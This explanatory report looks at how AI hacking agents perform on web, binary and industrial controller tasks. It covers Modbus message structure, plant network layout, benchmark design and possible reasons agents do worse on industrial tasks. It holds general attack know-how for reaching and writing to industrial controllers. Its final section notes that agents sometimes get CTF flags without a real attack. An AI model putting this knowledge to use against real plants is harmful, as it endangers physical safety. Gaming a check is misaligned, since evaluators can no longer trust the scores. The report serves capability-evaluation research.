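# How AI hacking ability differs across web, binary and industrial control system tasks

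## What attacking a website, a program and an industrial controller involves

An AI hacking agent is a language model that uses software tools to find and exploit security flaws with little or no human help. Researchers test these agents on websites, on compiled programs, and on the control systems that run pumps, circuit breakers and production lines. The agents handle websites and ordinary software far more reliably than some industrial controllers, although the gap shrank quickly during 2026. Scarce training material, the nature of the equipment, or both may explain the gap. Engineers still disagree about whether industrial security is a separate discipline or ordinary computer security in an unfamiliar setting.

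To judge between these explanations it helps to know what an attacker actually does in each case, starting with the most familiar.

### Websites

A website is a program that answers requests. The visitor's browser sends a few lines of text that name a page and include anything the visitor typed, and the server replies with more text. An attacker writes requests that the developer did not plan for. Suppose a shop displays invoice 1041 at an address ending in that number, and its software checks that the visitor has logged in but not whose invoice it is. A visitor who changes the number to 1042 will see another customer's invoice. Other flaws arise when the server treats data as instructions. For example, if it pastes a visitor's words into a database command, an attacker can type text that the database runs as a command.

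Most of what the attacker needs to know is public. Millions of sites share the same request format, a few database languages and a few dozen popular frameworks, so experience on one site carries over to the next. Attackers also learn from the server's replies. A server that cannot handle a request usually returns a numbered status, often with a plain-language explanation, and a carelessly configured one may return a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer observe in *CritBench* (2026) that tests of AI agents on ordinary computers often assume such detailed feedback.

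A successful attack on a website gives the attacker other people's records, an administrator's account, or the ability to run commands on the server. If an attempt fails, the attacker can normally try again by sending another request.

### Compiled programs

A binary is the file a compiler produces when it translates human-readable source code into instructions for a processor. In a binary task, the attacker analyses or exploits such a file, usually without the source code, and so must first work out what the program does. A disassembler turns the raw instructions into a list of elementary steps, such as copying a value, comparing it with another, or jumping elsewhere in the program if they match. A decompiler reconstructs something like the original source code, but usually without the names and comments that explained it.

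The classic flaw is memory corruption. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copies in the input without checking its length. A 200-byte name overflows into neighbouring memory, which may hold another variable or the address where the program should resume after the current function. Overwriting that address with random bytes makes the program jump to an invalid location and crash, but an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can control what the processor runs. This control, called code execution, is the usual goal. Getting from a crash to code execution takes most of the work, because modern operating systems randomise the layout of memory and block instructions from running in areas meant for data.

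A crash gives less explanation than a web server's error page, but with a debugger the attacker can see exactly which instruction failed and everything that was in the program's memory at that moment. The attacker also typically has a private copy of the program and can run it thousands of times without anyone noticing. Fuzzing depends on this access. A tool automatically generates malformed inputs and records which ones cause crashes or corrupt memory.

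### Industrial controllers

Websites and office software belong to information technology (IT), the computers and networks that store, process and move data. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT broadly enough to include building heating and door locks. The main part of OT is the industrial control system (ICS), which consists of the controllers, supervisory software and networks that run an industrial process.

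Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the direct control. A PLC is a rugged computer that repeats one routine for as long as it is running. For example, a PLC that keeps a water tank full first reads its inputs, including the signal from a level sensor. Its control program then compares the level with a set point, the level that the operators want. Finally, the PLC sets its outputs, switching the pump on or off. The water rises or falls, the sensor reading changes, and the next cycle begins. According to NIST, industrial control loops take from milliseconds to minutes to complete a cycle.

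Because of this routine, an attacker can change a value in the controller and achieve nothing. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways this can happen. The value may play no part in the process. The control program may overwrite it, perhaps on the next cycle. Or the change may take hold but be too weak to keep the equipment in an abnormal condition. Reading a secret file completes an attack on a web server, but after a successful write to a PLC, the attacker still has to look at the process to find out whether anything physical has happened.

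To know which changes would matter, an attacker has to understand the tank, furnace or power line under control and what would harm it. Little of this process knowledge is computer science. Many plants also have a safety system, whose sensors and controllers are often independent of the ordinary ones and bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. An attacker who wants lasting damage may have to deal with this system too.

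Attacks on some industrial devices overlap with binary tasks. *APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) describes small microcontrollers with 64 to 256 kilobytes of working memory, a single program and no conventional operating system. They have no command line for an intruder to take over and no files to steal. An attack succeeds by crashing the device or writing to the registers, the numbered storage cells that control its outputs. The crash can come from the same memory errors that affect desktop software, so an attacker may either exploit a flaw in the controller's program or send commands to the working controller.

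### The plant around the controller

People rarely deal with a PLC directly. Operators watch the process on screens called human-machine interfaces (HMIs), which show readings and alarms and let them change set points. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a power grid, they use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which gathers readings from many controllers and sends commands back. A control centre might poll its remote sites every five seconds or every minute. Engineers write and load the control programs from an engineering workstation, and a database called a historian stores past readings.

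The HMI and the engineering workstation can be more useful to an intruder than the PLC itself. The HMI labels its numbers because operators have to understand them, and the engineering workstation commonly holds the control program with its variable names.

The Purdue model is the standard map of an industrial company's systems, which it arranges in levels. A laboratory at Purdue University developed it in December 1990 and published it a year later, according to the US Department of Energy's *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation*. Packt's textbook chapter *The Purdue model for industrial control systems* describes six levels, numbered from the bottom. Level 0 is the physical process, with its sensors and actuators (the valves, motors and switches that act on it). Level 1 is basic control, where the PLCs sit. Level 2 holds the operator screens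 and SCADA, and Level 3 runs the site's operations, with systems such as the historian. The industrial demilitarised zone is a buffer between these levels and the business side, which has site offices and logistics at Level 4 and the corporate network at Level 5.

The Purdue model was created to show good practice in separating business networks from industrial ones, without security in mind. It came to be used for security because it shows where to put barriers. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow traffic only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at Level 1. The barriers matter most for the lowest levels. The SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* says that devices nearer the process have more power over it and fewer protections of their own, so they depend on the defences above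 them.

Much of an attack on an industrial system may involve no industrial technology, because plants increasingly build their supervisory systems from standard computers, operating systems and network equipment. An intruder who starts with an office worker's password can get much of the way to the controllers using ordinary IT skills, and may not meet an unfamiliar protocol until the last step or two.

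### Twelve bytes of Modbus

That last step involves an industrial protocol, the message format that controllers and their clients use. The best known is Modbus, which dates from 1979. To read two registers from a controller over a network, a client sends twelve bytes. The example below adapts one in *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006) from Modbus-IDA, the trade body then responsible for the protocol. Each pair of hexadecimal characters is one byte.

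| Bytes | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 01 | Transaction identifier | A number that the client picks and the controller copies into its reply, so that the client can match the two |
| 00 00 | Protocol identifier | Always zero for Modbus |
| 00 06 | Length | Six more bytes follow |
| FF | Unit identifier | Selects a device behind a gateway; FF is the usual filler when there is no gateway |
| 03 | Function code | Read holding registers, which are 16-bit cells that a client can read or write |
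| 00 04 | Starting address | The fifth register, because addresses count from zero |
| 00 02 | Quantity | Two registers |

None of the twelve bytes is a password, so in this original form of the protocol, any client that can reach the controller can send such a request unless the owner has added some barrier. A newer variant in the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* encrypts the messages as websites do and makes both sides prove their identity.

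The reply begins with a similar header, followed by the function code again, a count of the data bytes (four) and the data. If the data are 02 2B 00 64, they could be two separate numbers, 555 and 100. The first might be a temperature of 55.5 degrees, a flow of 555 litres a minute or the number of bottles filled. The two registers might also form one 32-bit number, 36,372,580. Nothing in the message shows which interpretation is correct. In an example from one controller manual on ManualsOnline, a client reads two registers to obtain a single temperature, but a reader needs that manual to know this.

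Modbus's designers deliberately left the meaning of registers to vendors. The *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (Modbus-IDA, 2006) describes the link between register numbers and the contents of the device as "totally vendor device specific". Świtalski and Górecki write in *A shared register specification as the source of complete Modbus RTU device support* (2026) that Modbus "carries no information about the meaning of the registers it transmits". The meanings are recorded in the device's own software, the client's software and the documentation, and manufacturers have to keep all three consistent.

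A web service, by contrast, typically returns each value with its label and unit. A request for the weather in Hamburg might return `{"city": "Hamburg", "temperature_c": 11.5}`, which a language model can understand even if it has never seen that service before.

Modbus errors are just as uninformative. If the client asks for a register that does not exist, the controller returns the function code with one bit changed (83 in place of 03) and the number 2, which means the address is invalid. If the client gets the protocol identifier wrong, the controller discards the message without replying. When a client writes a new value to a single register, the controller normally replies with a copy of the request. This confirms that the controller stored the value but gives no information about the physical result.

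An attacker can infer what some of the numbers mean by watching them over time. A number that only goes up is probably a counter, and one that drifts between 540 and 560 is probably a measurement. But if the attacker guesses wrong and then writes a new value, that can disturb a running plant.

### The protocols in use

Some industrial protocols give more information about what their data means than Modbus does. Zhou and colleagues note that the same pump command can be a named symbol on one PLC and a numbered register on another. The IEC 61850 family of standards, which electrical substations use, gives standard names to functions such as overcurrent protection. The difficulty of an industrial test therefore depends partly on which protocol it uses.

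| Protocol | Who uses it | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Makers of controllers, meters and motor drives in most industries | Free for many years; older copies remain public |
| S7comm | Siemens, for its S7 controllers and their software | Unpublished; outsiders have reverse-engineered it |
| ADS | Beckhoff, for its TwinCAT control software | Free, in Beckhoff's online documentation |
| MC/SLMP | Mitsubishi Electric, for its controllers and compatible equipment | Free, in Mitsubishi Electric's reference manuals |
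| IEC 61850 MMS | Grid operators, to read and command devices in a substation | Paid |
| IEC 61850 GOOSE | Grid operators, for fast event messages between protection devices | Paid |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | Grid operators, to link control centres with substations | Paid |

The Modbus Organization's page *Download Modbus specifications and implementation guides* now requires visitors to accept a licence, and at least one user has reported a registration fee. University servers still carry the 2006 editions, and *MODBUS Application Protocol* (Dube and Camerini, 2002), a public draft for the internet's standards body, sets out the function codes.

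A free specification explains how to form a valid message, but for Modbus that is the easy part, and the register list for a particular pump station may exist only in that station's files. Anyone can study even protocols whose standards are sold, such as IEC 61850 and IEC 60870-5-104, by reading the code of open-source software written for them.

### How researchers test agents

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message to a controller. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it submits an answer or runs out of time or budget.

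That other software is the scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and limits. Scaffolds differ a good deal in how much of the work they do. Keppler and colleagues built one with ready-made functions for reading and writing values over substation protocols, so the agent did not have to compose the messages itself. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a command line, Python and public protocol libraries, but the agents had to work out which protocol the controller used and how to configure a client for it. A score with one of these scaffolds is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do with the other.

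The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, or by giving some other answer that a program can check. CTFs suit websites and binaries because reading a protected secret is a reasonable proxy for a real break-in. They suit physical processes less well because equipment such as a tank contains no secret to retrieve. A tester can instead check the state of the target, such as whether a simulated breaker has opened.

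A cyber range is larger. It simulates a network of many machines on which an agent can safely try a multi-step attack, from a first foothold to a distant goal. It can include real or simulated industrial equipment. Simulated equipment is cheap and easy to reset, but a software copy of a controller reproduces only the behaviour its developers programmed.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the PLC is real and the plant is simulated. A computer calculates how the tank or furnace would behave and feeds the PLC the corresponding sensor readings. The PLC runs its normal cycle and sends back commands, which the computer uses to update the simulation. The agent has to deal with the PLC's actual protocol and timing, and the researchers can let the simulated tank overflow as often as they like.

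## Training coverage and the rival explanations for uneven skill

Uneven generalisation means that a model succeeds more often in one domain than in another on tasks of equal difficulty. If the tasks differ in difficulty, a model that solves most web tasks but few industrial ones may be worse at industrial work, or the industrial tasks may have been longer.

### Comparing domains at equal difficulty

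Researchers often measure a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software tasks, the shortest taking a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Most of the team worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran AI models on the same ones, and found that the models' success rate fell as the human time rose. They then fitted a curve for each model. With base-2 logarithms, as in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), it is:

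P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h/t)))

P(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number b sets how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. The table uses invented numbers, with b = 0.8.

| Time a person needs | Success with h = 8 hours | Success with h = 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
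| 1 hour | 92% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 31% | 8% |

Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon for both web and industrial tasks. If every web task takes a person one hour and every industrial task takes 16, the model will score 92% on the web tasks and 31% on the industrial ones. Task length alone produces this 61-point gap, so there is no uneven generalisation. Now suppose the horizon is eight hours for web tasks but two for industrial ones. If all the tasks take a person four hours, the model will score 69% on the web tasks and 31% on the industrial ones, and this gap reflects a difference in skill.

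Matching tasks by human time is hard because some people take much longer than others on the same task. In one of METR's checks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Familiarity probably matters for PLC tasks too. A controls engineer who knows the plant might need 20 minutes for a task that would take a web security specialist two days. If testers rate that task at 20 minutes, a model that fails it will look far weaker than if they rate it at two days.

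The exact shape of the curve matters less. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considered a simpler curve, in which every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. A model with a half-life of eight hours would succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks, which is close to the example above. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that such data cannot separate a change in risk during a task from differences between tasks. The same objection applies to comparisons between domains. A web task and an industrial task may take a person equally long and still differ in other ways that affect a model's success, such as how clearly the target reports errors.

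### Five explanations for a gap

A gap between web and industrial scores could have any of five causes, and several may operate together.

The model's training data may have included little industrial material. If so, the model should score higher on more common protocols, doing better with Modbus than with a single vendor's proprietary protocol. Extra training on industrial material should also raise its scores.

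Missing tools could produce the same pattern. A typical security test gives an agent programs for sending web requests and analysing binaries, but not necessarily a client for a particular PLC. Without a client, the agent has to build messages byte by byte. If missing tools are the main cause, giving the agent a working client should close most of the gap without any change to the model.

Poor feedback may also explain the uneven skill. Controllers often report failures less clearly than web servers do, and sometimes not at all. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents working on ordinary software tasks struggled when the environment lacked clear feedback loops. If feedback is the cause, agents should do badly on any kind of target that gives little of it, and clearer error messages should help them on industrial ones.

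The agents may also lack knowledge of the industrial process. In that case, they would connect to a controller, read its registers and write new values, but fail to disturb the process because they chose the wrong value or the wrong moment. A description of the plant should then help them more than a description of the protocol.

Finally, the gap may be partly an artefact of measurement. Industrial tests are few, and they differ in length, scaffold and scoring. Small tests are also noisy. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on a 20-task test will fall between about 28% and 72% roughly 95% of the time. If measurement explains part of the gap, the gap should shrink when the same model attempts tasks that take humans equally long, with the same tools and budget.

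These causes are hard to separate because they affect one another. For example, a model that has seen a protocol often enough in training can write its own client, so good training coverage makes missing tools less of a problem. An agent that understands the industrial process can also use a change in a sensor reading as feedback, even if the controller returns no explanation.

### How a model comes to know a subject

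Training coverage consists of the text a model sees in pretraining and the tasks it practices in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents and code. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer has the model attempt each task many times and grades the attempts, often with a program. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. For example, a model that learned what a debugger is in pretraining can learn when to use one through practice.

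For websites and ordinary software, the public internet has plenty of documentation, source code, descriptions of past flaws and solutions to old security exercises. Practice tasks are also easy to run at scale. A developer can put a web server or a vulnerable program in a small software package, copy it thousands of times and reset it in seconds, and a short script can check whether the agent has found the flag.

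Industrial systems offer models less training text and less practice. Register lists and control programs often stay in a plant's own files, so few reach a model's training text. Practice is also harder to set up. A real PLC runs in real time, so a developer cannot speed it up, and each extra copy is another piece of hardware. A program can check whether a register has changed, but it needs a simulated tank to check whether a tank has overflowed.

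Developers of leading models seldom publish what they trained on, so outsiders have to estimate coverage from public signs such as the number of code repositories on GitHub. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) argues that developers train models heavily on popular programming languages after pretraining, but that doing the same for rare languages with no commercial use would bring no return. This argument applies only partly to industrial systems, which are obscure but commercially important, so a developer could have reason to build practice tasks for PLCs.

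Such tasks can be built. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects PLC programs to a simulated plant with conveyors, lifts and grippers, and grades the result automatically. It tests models, but the same kind of simulator could train them, so a shortage of industrial practice may not last.

### Word counts and accuracy

Research from the early 2020s, when researchers could still search the full training text of some large models, provides good evidence that models do best on the material that appears most often in their training text.

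Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They then compared these counts with how often models answered correctly. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

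To test whether rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured how accurately people answered the same kind of question with the background text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves had improved accuracy.

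*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in arithmetic, where frequency should not matter. The researchers asked GPT-J-6B, a small open model, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and counted how often each number appeared in its training text. Given two worked examples, the model was 78 percentage points more accurate on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth, even though the rare numbers had also appeared millions of times.

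The effect was much weaker for easier operations. The gap was 17 points for addition, and it nearly disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. This may be because frequency matters most while a model still relies on remembered examples, and less once it has learned a general rule. If the same holds for industrial protocols, a model could handle one that rarely appeared in its training data, provided it had learned how network protocols work in general.

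Both studies tested small or old models, and in the main experiments the models had to answer from memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the relevant Wikipedia paragraph, most of the disadvantage on rare facts disappeared. A hacking agent is closer to this condition, because it can often search the web or read a manual. But it also has to write messages or programs that work, which takes more than one fact from the manual.

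### Rarely used programming languages

Programming problems can test that kind of skill, because the same problem can be set in a popular language and in an obscure one, and a computer can check both answers. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) does this with three sets of problems in nine languages. The languages range from Python, with 21.5 million public GitHub repositories, to Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages with 2,900 and 400.

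| Group of languages | Public repositories per language | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | About 19 to 22 million | 79% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,000 to 981,000 | 62% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 9% |

No model solved more than about 1% of the hardest problems in Gleam or MoonBit. Most failures in those two languages were syntax errors, where the code broke the language's grammar and could not run. In the better-known languages, syntax errors usually accounted for less than a tenth of failures, though in Java they accounted for around 30%.

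The drop between the top two groups is small given that the amount of public code in their languages differs by a factor of 20 or more. Popularity was not the only influence, since the models did better in Lua than in R even though R has nearly twice as many repositories. Perhaps this is because Lua looks more like Python. Models may likewise have little trouble with an obscure industrial protocol if it resembles a familiar one.

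The team then tried to make up for the missing training. Showing a model five solved examples helped somewhat, and giving it passages from the language's documentation usually helped less. Further pretraining on the little public code available worked best of the standard methods, but models still solved only about 15% of the hardest problems. A more elaborate version, which preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, solved more than 25% of them. The models were old by the standards of late 2026. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, had training data that ended in October 2023, before the first stable version of either language.

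The drop is larger still in *EsoLang-Bench*, where Sharma and Chopra tested models in five deliberately strange programming languages. A Brainfuck program consists of eight symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11% in any of the five. Every prompt included the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised the average by less than one point.

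These languages are rare, with 340 to 60,000 times fewer repositories than Python by the authors' count, but the authors acknowledge that the languages are also difficult by design. The result therefore cannot show how much of the drop comes from lack of training and how much from the languages themselves. The same problem arises with industrial controllers, which are less familiar than websites and also behave differently.

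### Programs for industrial controllers

Writing PLC programs is one industrial skill that researchers have measured in some detail. It is engineering rather than hacking, but an attacker would need it to alter a control program. Most studies use Structured Text, one of the languages in IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC programming. *LLM4SFC* (2025) notes that Structured Text resembles Pascal and C, and that models do less well on sequential function charts, which are usually diagrams.

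Researchers treated unfamiliarity as the main obstacle and built checks into early systems to compensate. LLM4PLC (Fakih et al., 2024) passes a model's program through a grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verifier, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC divides the work among several agents that look up examples, plan, write code, debug it and check it. Later systems include AutoPLC, which uses error messages from a vendor's own compiler, and SemaPLC, which also runs the program.

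The original papers used different tasks and definitions of success, which makes their scores hard to compare, so Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote a common test of 301 Structured Text tasks for *Compilation Is Not Correctness*. They ran each generated program alongside a correct one and compared the outputs after every scan (one pass through the PLC's cycle). When GPT-5.5 was tested in September 2026, 97% of its programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly. On average across eight models, 85% compiled and 75% behaved correctly.

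The elaborate systems added little when tested in simplified versions without formal verification. Agents4PLC averaged 76%, LLM4PLC 74% and AutoPLC 63%, against 75% for just asking the model. Agents4PLC's small advantage was within the margin of error. The full systems might do better, but current models evidently need less help with Structured Text than was expected when LLM4PLC was designed.

A rough comparison with general programming supports this. GPT-4o solved 73% of the Structured Text tasks. In the study by Giagnorio and colleagues, the same model solved 78% to 91% of Python problems, 32% to 64% of Racket problems and 1% to 20% of Gleam problems, depending on the problem set. Structured Text therefore looks more like a moderately popular language than an unknown one. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's skill in Structured Text, because many of those tasks came from public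 repositories that it may have seen in training.

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results with weaker models. It tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, including Structured Text, and on average only 12% of the programs did what the task required. Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in scores, and differences between models for 8%. The study left out the leading closed models, and four of the seven it tested had eight billion parameters or fewer. The result shows that small models can fail at unfamiliar languages, but it is poor evidence of how an agent built on a leading model would perform.

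In the test by Chen and colleagues, 3% of GPT-5.5's programs failed to compile, and 12% compiled but then failed. If the model did not know the language, most of its failures would be programs that do not compile. Across five of the models, common faults included updating outputs in the wrong order and mishandling time. One program by GPT-4o gave wrong outputs for two scans before a reset corrected them, so a test that checked only the last scan would have missed the mistake. Such a test would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs.

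Performance drops further when a program has to control equipment. In PLCWorld, Kim and colleagues gave models a description of the devices, sensors and safety rules, then ran the programs the models wrote against a simulated plant. A program might have to close a gripper around an object and then raise a lift. If it waits a fixed time instead of checking that the gripper has closed, the lift may rise without the object.

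GPT-5.5 completed 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, in which the program it wrote had to manage a single function or several steps of one job. It completed 25% of the hard cases, in which independent jobs shared equipment, and its programs broke safety rules in many of them. The other models' scores fell similarly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, completed nearly all the easy cases but fewer than a fifth of the hard ones.

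Versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC brought no consistent improvement here either, and one case shows why automatic checks may not help. Agents4PLC wrote a program that held an object until the receiving device confirmed it had the object, but the device could not confirm until the program let go. Agents4PLC had also written the checks, which contained the same mistake, so the program passed them and then got stuck.

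These results seem to favour the process-knowledge explanation over simple unfamiliarity with the language. The models had trouble working out how several machines would interact over time, even though the descriptions told them how the equipment behaved. They also had only one attempt and could not watch the simulation to correct the program. An agent that could do so might do much better. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) proposes a different remedy, an assistant that keeps information about a particular plant and lets the engineer approve each step that would affect it.

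### Learning during the task

An agent may perform well even on tasks that its training covered poorly. If it has never used a protocol, it can read the manual, try a request, look at the reply and correct its mistakes. Industrial protocols are also less unusual than they sound, since many of their messages have the same basic parts as Modbus messages. An agent that has worked with dozens of other protocols can guess much of the structure of a new one, write a small client in Python and test the client with a harmless read request.

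The best evidence for this argument comes from the same strange languages that models failed at in EsoLang-Bench. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reused the 80 problems in four of the five languages. This time each model worked as an agent that could edit files, run its programs any number of times and reuse code from earlier problems, and it had three chances to submit an answer.

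GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, solved 99.7% of the problems on average. In Brainfuck, it had solved 2.5% of the problems from a prompt alone and 6% with five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code. As an agent, it solved 99%. In Whitespace, its score rose from zero to 100%. Nothing suggests that the model's training changed between the two experiments, so the difference almost certainly came from what it could do during the task.

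The strongest agents succeeded largely by writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck code, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. They tested the output and fixed the Python when it failed. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code. Training coverage still mattered, but coverage of a popular language made up for the lack of it in an obscure one. An agent could work with a PLC in a similar way, by writing a client in Python.

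This ability varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25%, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 11%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to popular Python projects, the same three scored between 73% and 80%. A model's skill with familiar software is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle something new. Access to an interpreter is also not enough by itself. In an earlier trial on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

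Sharma and colleagues also tried to help the weaker agents, testing knowledge and tools separately. Written advice based on the strong agents' methods made almost no difference. A small library of working Python code, with no solved problems in it, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Haiku. Working code may therefore help middling agents more than written advice does, while the weakest agents may be unable to use either and the strongest can write the code themselves.

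Opus also solved more problems when the researchers let it run more tests, but Haiku stayed close to zero however many it was allowed. A larger budget on an industrial test may likewise widen the gap between strong and weak agents by helping only the strong ones.

This success may not carry over to a plant. A Brainfuck interpreter has a complete public specification, runs on the agent's own computer, and prints the program's output and any errors. The agent can also restart it without consequence. A controller may have none of these advantages. Without a list of what the registers mean, the agent has to experiment, which on a running plant can alert the operators or trip a safety system. The agent may then be unable to restart the process and try again.

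The models may also have had more training in these languages than outsiders can tell, because the companies do not disclose their training data. Sharma and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. GPT-5.4 scored very low without tools, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers.

The experiments with languages therefore make the coverage explanation weaker than it looked in 2022, at least for the strongest agents. Poor coverage greatly hurt models that had to answer from memory or from documentation alone, but it hurt agents that could run their work and see the result much less. Whether agents can learn this way on industrial equipment depends on the feedback, tools and documentation available, and the rival explanations differ most on these factors.

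### Predictions for tests of industrial skill

| Explanation | Expected result if it is right | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Little training coverage | Scores follow how common a protocol is in public code, and industrial training raises them | Agents handle obscure protocols as well as common ones after reading a manual |
| Missing tools and client software | A working client closes most of the gap | Agents with a working client still fail |
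| Poor feedback | Agents also do badly on ordinary software that fails silently, and clearer errors help them on controllers | Agents fail even when the target explains each error |
| Missing process knowledge | Agents read and write values but seldom cause a lasting physical effect, and a description of the plant helps | Agents fail mostly before they can exchange valid messages |
| Measurement effect | The gap shrinks when tasks match in human time, scaffold and budget | A large gap remains after careful matching |

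## Results on web and binary tasks

How far AI agents lag on industrial control system tasks depends partly on how well they do on web and binary tasks, for which training text and practice tasks are plentiful. Web and binary scores rose so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that a six-month-old result may come from a much weaker model than current ones.

### Competitions and isolated tasks

By late 2025, a leading model could compete with skilled human hackers in live CTF contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do as attackers, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three of them. The organisers had written the tasks for these events, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. At ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest contests, GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams, although for some tasks a person pasted in the text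 and relayed error messages.

In one task that resembled industrial control, GPT-5 had to write a program that made a simulated power supply follow a changing target voltage. In just under 20 minutes, it read the simulator's source code, reconstructed the circuit and wrote a controller that kept the error well below the limit. Only 36 human teams solved the task. GPT-5 could evidently apply control theory when it had a complete description of the process and could test its answer offline, but an intruder in a real plant may have neither advantage.

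The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, grades its isolated CTFs from non-expert to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. The model could use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) in each run.

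AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software, but with an 80% success threshold. The tasks test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

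AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly the horizon of the best models is doubling. AISI's November 2025 estimate was every eight months, which would nearly triple the horizon in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by almost six over the same period.

By May 2026, models seemed to be improving faster than even the faster trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. At the February rate, going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one would have taken nearly two years.

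Six tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely, especially as AISI has timed few people on them. The longest task takes only 12 hours, which is too short to measure the limits of the newest models. AISI also combines all the skills into one figure, which hides any difference between web and binary tasks.

### How agents obtain the flags

An agent can submit a correct flag without attacking anything, because it may have remembered the answer, found a published solution or come across the flag in plain view. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts at 240 CTF tasks by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the logs contained a working attack, and for another 10.9% they contained reasoning that led to the flag and that a human reviewer could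 confirm. For the other 16.2%, the logs contained neither.

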